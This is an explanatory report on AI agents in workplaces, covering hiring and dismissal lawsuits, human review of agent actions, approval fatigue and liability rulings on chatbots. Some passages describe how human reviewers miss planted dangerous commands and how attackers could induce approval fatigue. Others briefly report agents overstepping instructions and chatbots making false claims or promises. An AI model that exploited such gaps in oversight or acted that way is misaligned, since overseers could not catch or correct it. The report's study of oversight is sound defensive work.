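These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none followed a real employer's system through to the people it hired. Their results differ on the direction of racial bias, so an employer can't rely on someone else's audit. It has to test its own model with its own job advertisement, and repeat the test when either changes. A bias towards women or Black applicants is no safer legally, because American discrimination law also protects men and White applicants.

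### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him about 100 times. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley sued the vendor rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether American employment law applied to Workday. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, though not as an employment agency. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and federal discrimination law counts an employer's agents as employers. Lin reasoned that if Mobley's allegations were true, Workday was rejecting some applicants and advancing others, a job employers had traditionally done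 themselves and had partly handed over to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue a claim of disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it.

In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday said in its filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

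Lin's latest reported ruling came on 22 June 2026. Workday argued that California's discrimination law shouldn't cover people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected that argument for now because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also allowed Jill Hughes to proceed with her claim that the software disadvantages people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits. The case does not appear to have reached trial by early December 2026, so nobody has established that Workday's tools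 discriminate.

A Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools look only at qualifications and "don't make hiring decisions", and that its customers control the whole process. Whether the tools make decisions depends on what "decision" means. If an employer receives 400 applications and reads only the 20 ranked highest, the ranking has determined most of the outcome, even if the employer was free to read the rest. The plaintiffs still have to prove that employers used the tools this way and that the results harmed protected groups. A win against Workday wouldn't necessarily free the employers from liability, since an employer can be liable alongside its agent.

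### From a warning to a dismissal

Automated discipline has existed for years. In a legal dispute over its Baltimore warehouse, Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. It later said supervisors could overrule the system.

In 2026, language models also seem to influence layoffs, though the evidence is thin. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* repeats a survey finding that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to cut. It also mentions a complaint by Meta employees that the company's AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave. A tool could do this without health data if it compares output over a year, because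 a worker who spent three months in hospital would look about 25% less productive.

### What Uber called human review

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union. In one case, four drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, so an important question was whether a person had really taken part in the decisions to remove them.

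Uber said that people made the decisions to close accounts. Its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two employees on a risk team then examined the case and had to agree before closing an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Under internal protocols, they were to consider facts beyond the software's output. A lower court accepted Uber's claim in 2021.

The appeal court rejected Uber's claim of human review for three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber hadn't shown how the employees influenced the outcome, and that there was no evidence anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the review as only a symbolic act. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account, which made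 real human involvement plausible.

Uber lost because it couldn't show what its employees had done. A company whose reviewers are careful but keep no record might lose for the same reason. The court did not find that the three drivers were innocent, or that two employees can never be enough.

The drivers also claimed a right to an explanation of matters such as Ola's fraud scores and how Uber matched drivers with passengers, and the court largely granted their requests. The companies had to disclose which factors went into the decisions and roughly how much weight each carried. They objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that refusing all disclosure was neither necessary nor proportionate.

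Metikoš (*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023) welcomes this but criticises the court for limiting the right to decisions made entirely by software. Many workers whose managers relied heavily on a score would get no explanation of it. He prefers the broader reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which once granted a request for an explanation even though a person had taken part in the decision. His worry is reasonable, because under the court's reading an employer that adds a real human reviewer may owe the worker less information about the software.

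In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the information it owed them and had built up €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at €4,000 a day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. One of the drivers later settled after Uber apologised and admitted a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court*, which summarises a newspaper report.

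A much larger penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection regulator CNIL, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, with no human involvement. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022. Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that the fine was disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. TaxiPoint reports that Uber has appealed, so the findings and the amount could change.

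### California and the Platform Work Directive

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the act, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes it, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it used the system. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them.

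The law is narrower than its nickname suggests, since it doesn't cover hiring, shifts, promotions or gig workers who are independent contractors. Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have covered them all, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The new law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer may claim that the score was only one of several factors.

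Corroboration may be a weak check too, because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse scanner breaks and records a worker as idle for three hours. A manager who checks the system's score against the scanner's log will find that they match. He would discover the fault only if he asked the worker or checked other evidence, such as the parcels she packed.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for the workers it covers, who find jobs through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Only a person may suspend a worker or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations.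 The directive doesn't cover every employer that uses algorithms to manage staff. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* sets out its definition of a platform, which the kettle shop would not meet merely because an agent schedules its warehouse staff.

Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for turning the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Lithuania had joined them by the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic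 had partly complied. A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes its own law.

Several American rules cover decisions that SB 947 leaves out:

| Place | Main rule | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Tools that largely drive hiring or promotion decisions need a yearly independent bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
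| California, civil rights regulations | Discrimination law covers automated systems in hiring and employment, and employers must keep the data for four years | Since October 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers and applicants when they use it in decisions such as hiring and dismissal | Since January 2026 |
| California, AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety | From January 2027 |

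An audit rule does little if each employer decides whether it applies. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits of hiring software that New York City requires and found only 18. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. But an employer could also decide privately that the rule didn't apply because its recruiter, rather than the software, had the final say.

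### Consistency against a right of reply

Employers argue that software applies the same standard to everyone, faster and with less personal prejudice, and some good evidence supports them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored job test for low-skilled service work. After the change, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or poor judgment.

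*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that a recruitment company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with either a person or a language-model voice agent. The agent's interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after a month. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the study supports letting an agent conduct interviews but doesn't test whether it should decide whom to hire.

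A model that ranks whichever résumé it processes first more highly isn't consistent in any useful sense. When a model is consistent, many employers may use it and repeat the same mistake, which could shut an applicant out of an entire industry. A prejudiced manager can do a lot of harm, but only in one office. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview at each of 100 companies. If the companies judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.6% (0.95^100). If they all use the same score, it could be as high as 95%.

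Workers object that they can't see how the software judges them and have nobody to appeal to. The Uber cases support both complaints, since drivers had to go to court to learn why they had lost their accounts. But human managers also give poor reasons or none, and most American employers may legally dismiss someone without giving any. Replacing an agent with a manager who gives no reasons wouldn't help those workers much, so their complaint is a case for giving workers reasons and a hearing whether an agent or a person makes the decision.

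### Where a manager must decide

The kettle shop's agent can draft rotas, arrange swaps and book interviews without approval. It should not be allowed to change a published shift unless the worker agrees, or to cut anyone's weekly hours below a set minimum. A manager should also see each worker's total hours over three months, because a slow reduction won't show in a single rota.

The agent can calculate performance scores if workers can see the underlying data and correct it. A score shouldn't change anyone's shifts or pay automatically.

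The agent can reject job applicants who lack a requirement that anyone could check, such as a forklift licence, as long as it tells them why and lets them reply. Jill Hughes, an applicant, says some of her rejections wrongly claimed she lacked the minimum requirements. The agent may rank the remaining applicants, but the recruiter should also read a random 20 of the 380 applications below the cut. If the recruiter would have interviewed four of those 20, the agent has probably ranked about 76 good applicants too low.

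A manager must decide whether to discipline or dismiss a worker. The agent may collect records, including those in the worker's favour, but the manager must speak to the worker before deciding and then give reasons that make sense without the agent's score. One such reason is "you left the loading door open on three nights after two warnings", which the worker can dispute. Someone other than the manager should hear any appeal. The accountable owner, perhaps the head of human resources, needs the authority to stop a dismissal that the manager can't explain.

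A real danger may not leave time to hear the worker's side first. If sensors suggest that a forklift driver is drunk, the agent can call a supervisor immediately and disable the forklift as soon as it has stopped safely. The driver should keep his pay until someone has heard him, so that a mistaken suspension costs the company money and gives it a reason to finish the review quickly.

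## Does a human who approves each action catch the mistakes?

A manager who decides on two dismissals a year can spend days on each, but most people who approve an agent's actions have far less time. Suppose one reviewer at the kettle shop has to accept or refuse 400 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 2% of the proposals are harmful, she sees eight of them a day. If she catches half, she approves the other four.

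A more accurate agent would make fewer errors, but each one might be harder to catch. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a particular object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved 300 good refunds in a row has little reason to expect that the next one is bad.

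The assumption that she catches half of the errors also looks generous in light of recent experiments.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong refund, the reviewer needs time to open the order and information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent misread the delivery record, a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of it will find nothing wrong. The reviewer must also know the refund policy well enough to notice when the agent misapplies it, and have the authority to reject the refund.

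She must also be able to refuse without extra work or a penalty. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation, and the shop measures her by proposals handled per hour, she will soon learn to approve. People who use an agent for their own work face a similar conflict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences.

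Even a reviewer with all these advantages may give in to automation bias, either by accepting a wrong recommendation or by overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. Approving each action guards only against the first error, since a reviewer who approves work orders never sees a repair that the agent failed to propose.

### Ben Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, just over half of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials must be free to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human review. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that all of these policies rely on.

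He cites police in London, who judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Explaining a system's output doesn't reliably help either, and in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

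Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and gives its buyers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man over a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants government agencies to explain in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their reviewers can do what the policy expects. The public would then have to approve the plan. A company deploying a refund agent has no equivalent of public approval, but it can still test its reviewers before relying on them.

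His evidence may understate how well people can review some of an agent's work, because a reviewer can check facts such as whether a kettle arrived, unlike a judge predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. But experiments with agents show that people often miss errors they could have found by checking.

### Reviewers who copied a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equivalent qualifications. The researchers included a fifth, clearly unqualified candidate partly to hide the purpose of the study. Anyone who did not choose him had to choose two candidates from one group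 and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. They used 1,526 completed scenarios in the analysis. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| What the AI recommended | Estimated chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| White candidates more often | 75% |
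| Non-White candidates more often | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time in one version and 26% in the other, and participants copied it almost exactly. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them.

Participants weren't professional recruiters, and the candidates were more evenly matched than usual, which made it easy to follow the AI. But the even match also made the bias hard to catch, because the recommended candidates were qualified and each choice was defensible by itself. More time per case might not have helped much. An employer can detect this kind of error only by counting choices across many cases.

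The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% among people who first took a test of their unconscious associations. However, none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

### Fifty prompts later

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the company's decision to replace many human approvals in its programming agent with an automated check. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

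Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a 13.6% refusal rate, the kettle shop's reviewer would catch about one of the eight errors she reviews each day.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped just under 90%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and clearly dangerous commands are fairly easy for software to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The check missed 17% of them, and Anthropic warned that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

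*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, also considers this growing carelessness, known as approval fatigue, a serious weakness. Attackers could cause it deliberately. For example, a fraudster might send the kettle shop 50 honest-looking complaints about trivial sums before making a large false claim.

People seem to examine plans more closely than single steps. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a user can at least compare a plan with what they wanted.

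### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that were harder to see. They had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a shop would learn little by asking its reviewer whether she is sure. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

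Seeing an obvious failure made participants more attentive only briefly, if at all. They caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the task immediately after an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and overall, participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

The agent's own account of its work can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

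In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new display based on the list. It helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

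Experts catch more mistakes than novices but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. To review an agent's refunds, a company should therefore choose someone who knows refunds well, even if she has hardly used an agent.

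### The moral crumple zone

When an error gets past the reviewer, a person who had little control over the system often takes the blame for its failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers.

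An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter automation complacency. Before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

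Elish's concept only partly fits this case, because the driver could have watched the road. But Uber had left the driver alone to do a tedious job that people are known to do badly, and only the driver was convicted.

The kettle shop's reviewer could easily end up in the same position. If the shop names her as the accountable owner because she clicks "approve", she can be blamed for mistakes, but no one has been given control over the agent. The owner should be the person who decides what the agent may do and how many proposals each reviewer gets, such as the head of customer service. If a bad refund goes through, that person should explain why the reviewer had only 72 seconds to check it. The reviewer should still answer for carelessness, such as never opening the order when she had ten minutes to check it.

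An owner can also become a crumple zone, blamed for mistakes they couldn't prevent. A head of customer service doesn't control the system if they ask for a second reviewer, are refused the money and have no power to slow the agent down.

### When people and machines do better together

The evidence for human review is better than these failures suggest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same team with many more results, found a gain of 0.53 and a loss of 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses.

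The average combines two opposite effects, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out using Vaccaro and colleagues' results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone; a person who is worse at the task will often overrule the AI when it is right.

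Human approval is most useful where the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. A warehouse manager may know that a worker left the loading door open because its motor was broken, even if nobody recorded the fault. As agents improve, there will probably be fewer tasks on which a person's judgment raises average accuracy. But a reviewer can be useful even if she lowers average accuracy. If she wrongly refuses ten $60 refunds but stops a mistaken payment of $50,000, she has prevented a much larger loss than she caused.

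People also don't always copy the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessments of their patients. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they found no sign of copying. The doctors may have used the assessments critically or just ignored them, so the result doesn't show that they would have caught a dangerous error.

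### Planted errors, first judgments and deep samples

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors. Airports do this with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and alerts the screener afterwards that they were fake. The kettle shop could plant ten wrong proposals among the reviewer's 400 each day, for a total of 200 over 20 working days. If she caught 100 of them, her real catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 43% and 57%.

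The planted actions must never take effect, even if she approves them. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the request changed. The shop also has to count the good proposals she refuses, since someone who refused everything would catch every planted error. Nobody seems to have published a direct trial of whether planted errors make people better at supervising agents. Planting makes errors less rare, which should help, but visible failures affected programmers only briefly, which suggests that the shop would have to keep planting them.

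Another method is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the agent's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first, including this one, led them to accept wrong advice less often, but people liked the most effective designs least. The method takes nearly as long as doing the job without an agent, so it is impractical for 400 refunds but worthwhile for a dismissal or the deferral of a critical repair, where the agent's recommendation could otherwise shape how the manager reads the evidence.

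The shop can also have its reviewer look closely at fewer cases. Suppose it sorts the 400 proposals by risk, and the 40 riskiest contain four of the eight errors. She spends nine minutes on each of those 40, six hours in all, and the agent carries out the other 360 without approval. If she catches 80% of the errors in her 40, she prevents about three harmful actions a day, compared with about one if she reviewed all 400 and caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%.

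In the remaining two hours, she can investigate 12 of those 360, chosen at random, for ten minutes each. Over a month she would check 240 and find perhaps two or three errors, but she would have time to find out why each one happened. If the agent misreads one carrier's delivery records, the shop can correct that fault and search for every customer it affected.

### Approve first or check later

The better use of a reviewer's time depends on whether the action can wait and whether people can undo it:

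| | People can undo it cheaply | People can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It can wait | The agent acts, and people check a random sample | A person approves it first, with enough time to examine the evidence |
| It can't wait | The agent acts within permission limits, and people check soon afterwards | A fixed rule or separate protective system acts, and the agent can't override it |

Prior approval is worthwhile for dismissals, closed bank accounts and deferred repairs to critical equipment. There are relatively few of these decisions, a day's delay usually does little harm if any immediate danger is already under control, and a mistake can have very serious consequences. For a small price change or a new order in a queue, approval mostly takes attention the reviewer needs elsewhere. Claude Code's automatic mode applies this principle. It lets the agent edit files within a project without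 any check, because programmers can review and restore earlier versions, but it checks commands that could do lasting damage.

The shop should check a sample of the agent's completed actions every day to catch errors before they accumulate. If the error rate rises, the owner should reduce the agent's permissions.

Sometimes a short delay makes an action reversible. For example, the shop can hold the agent's emails to customers for 30 minutes so that a reviewer can cancel any that look wrong. The shop should require approval for the few emails that could do serious harm, such as one telling a customer that a kettle is safe to use after it gave him an electric shock.

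## Who answers in law for what an agent does?

If a shop's AI agent tells a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe and he gets hurt, he can't sue the agent, because software has no legal standing and no money. He has to bring his claim against the company that used the agent, the company that built it or a person at one of them. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents so far, and the best-known ruling is about a chatbot, in a dispute over about $650.

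### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

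Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024), where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim that many later accounts attribute to Air Canada itself. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

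Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada said that the correct information was on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded the $650.88 that Moffatt had paid above that, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

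The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada, though other courts may follow it if they find it persuasive. Hedley (2024), in a message to a private law mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued its case badly. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, and it did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, so it probably wasn't a language model. A company that could show it had tested its agent carefully might do better.

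### False titles and a promise of 100,000 yuan

That defence might not work in Germany. Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors, had a chatbot that described both as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer organisation sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot was part of the business, not a third party (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The company was responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data. The court ordered it to stop making the false claims but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling isn't final.

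DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the two cases as a possible trend towards strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. This fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one, because the Canadian tribunal found Air Canada careless, although it had little evidence beyond the wrong answer. As of June 2026, the law firm had found no similar American decision. However, California's AB 316 prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

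A Chinese court, by contrast, did not hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to City News Service, the court held that AI can't make a legally recognised expression of intent. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the court also classed the chatbot's output as a service, not a product.

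The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Liang had little reason to think that a general chatbot could promise payment on its developer's behalf, while Moffatt had asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's own fares. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* draws a similar distinction from the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. A chatbot's actual authority depends on the instructions the business gave it, while its apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe it could do.

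Suppose the kettle shop's agent offers a customer 15% off, although its instructions forbid discounts. The customer can't see the instructions, and many shops offer 15% off, so he has a good argument that the shop must honour the price. A customer who tricks the agent into selling him a kettle for $1 has a much weaker argument.

The outcome of a contract dispute may also depend on what each side knew, which is hard to establish when software made the deal. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, had cancelled the trades as a mistake. The court considered what the programmer of the winning trader's software had known when he wrote it, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and held Quoine in breach of contract. This approach works for software that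 follows fixed rules chosen by a programmer, but nobody chooses the exact terms that a language-model agent offers, so a court may have to ask what the company knew about its agent's past behaviour.

### When a score is already a decision

An agent can also harm someone without telling them anything false, for example by giving them a low score. Article 22 of the GDPR, which drivers used against Uber, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

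In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to reveal what went into it or how much each factor counted. It claimed that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

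The EU court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose agent scores 400 job applicants for an employer that reads only the top 20, in which case the vendor could no longer argue that a recruiter makes every decision. But the judgment doesn't establish how heavily people must rely on a score before it counts as a decision. A credit score is harder to classify when the bank refuses 60% of low-scoring applicants than when it refuses nearly all of them.

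In 2025 the same court ruled that companies must explain in understandable terms how they actually used a person's data in an automated decision, and that a formula alone isn't enough. A company using a language-model agent may struggle to meet that standard, because the reasons the agent gives for a score may not be what produced it.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Britain loosened its version in 2025, and companies there can now make many more of the decisions it covers by software alone if they inform people and let them contest the result.

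### The AI Act's duties for deployers

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on high-risk systems, meaning those in categories that the Act considers especially dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of these systems must do:

- Give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
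- Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and regulator if it appears to endanger people.
- Keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.
- Tell workers before using the system on them, and tell other people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

The reviewer with 72 seconds per refund would hardly have "the necessary support" if these rules covered her job. The IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart isn't enough to prove oversight. A company needs to record who the reviewer is, what she may decide and when she must step in.

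These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act to delay the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

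The Act treats the five settings very differently:

| Setting | Is an agent high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Prices | Usually not, but setting individual life or health insurance premiums is |
| Fraud | Not for detecting financial fraud; flagging public benefit claims is |
| Equipment | Only in certain safety roles, such as in electricity or water supply |
| Customer priority | Usually not; credit scoring and ranking emergency calls are |
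| Workforce | Yes for most hiring, evaluation, promotion and dismissal; for allocating tasks, if it uses workers' behaviour or traits |

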